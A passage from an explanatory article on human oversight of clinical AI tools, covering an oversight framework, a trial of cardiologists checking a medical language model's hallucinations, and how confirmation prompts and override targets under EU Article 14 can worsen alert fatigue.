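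The framework applies this to AI that reads scans. A radiologist corrects the report for one patient, a clinical safety officer reviews trends in the errors, and a governance committee limits the AI to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend the AI and report the problem to the vendor. One person can have several roles, so the radiologist can also report a pattern of errors to the safety officer.

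According to the framework, people can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the ability to act and an action that is feasible at the time. The nurse with 95 dismissals had an alert in every case, so her three mistakes were probably failures of interpretation, which training or more time might reduce. The nurses on the ward with missing alerts lacked the information, which training could not have supplied.

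The researchers applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it exposed a gap in the plan, because two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. The researchers haven't measured whether organizations that use the template have fewer accidents. They define effective oversight by whether it reduces harm, and they acknowledge that regulators will find it hard to test whether an organization has complied.

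### Whether removing the person would be worse

A third reply is that an imperfect overseer may still be better than none. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented information) in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of the hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall than those of cardiologists working without it. The trial didn't test the model alone, so it can't show how much harm the cardiologists prevented. But if nobody had checked the answers, at least some of the hallucinations would have reached patients' care plans.

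Green objects to approving a bad system on the grounds that a person will review its output, when no one has tested whether that person can do the job. He doesn't propose simply removing the reviewer. A hospital that finds its nurses can't catch a model's mistakes can limit the model to safer uses or stop using it.

### Whether compliance adds more prompts to ignore

Organizations may respond to these rules by adding warnings and confirmation boxes. At Mayo, regulatory or compliance alerts already caused around half of the interruptions. Under Article 14, a vendor might try to keep overseers aware of automation bias by showing a message with every output: "AI can make mistakes. Confirm that you have reviewed this result."

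Suppose a hospital's AI tools produce 500 outputs a day and staff take four seconds to confirm each one. They would spend 33 minutes a day clicking, and the log would show a review of every output even if nobody had read any of them, so the confirmations could create a complete record without improving oversight. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that language models play in human decisions, cites research suggesting that prompts that make people stop and think can also worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians.

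Targets carry a similar risk. EDPS suggests override frequency as one possible measure of oversight. If managers told the nurse with 95 dismissals to cut them to 80, she would have to act on 15 more alerts. Only three of her dismissals were wrong, so at least 12 of those responses would be unnecessary.

Article 14 doesn't require a prompt with each output. A hospital can use examples of the tool's real mistakes to teach staff about automation bias, record overrides automatically, and have the owner review a sample of them. An optional comment box is also useful, since clinicians' comments have revealed several broken alerts. If a hospital adds a confirmation box, it should monitor the box like any other alert and remove it if people click through without changing what they do.
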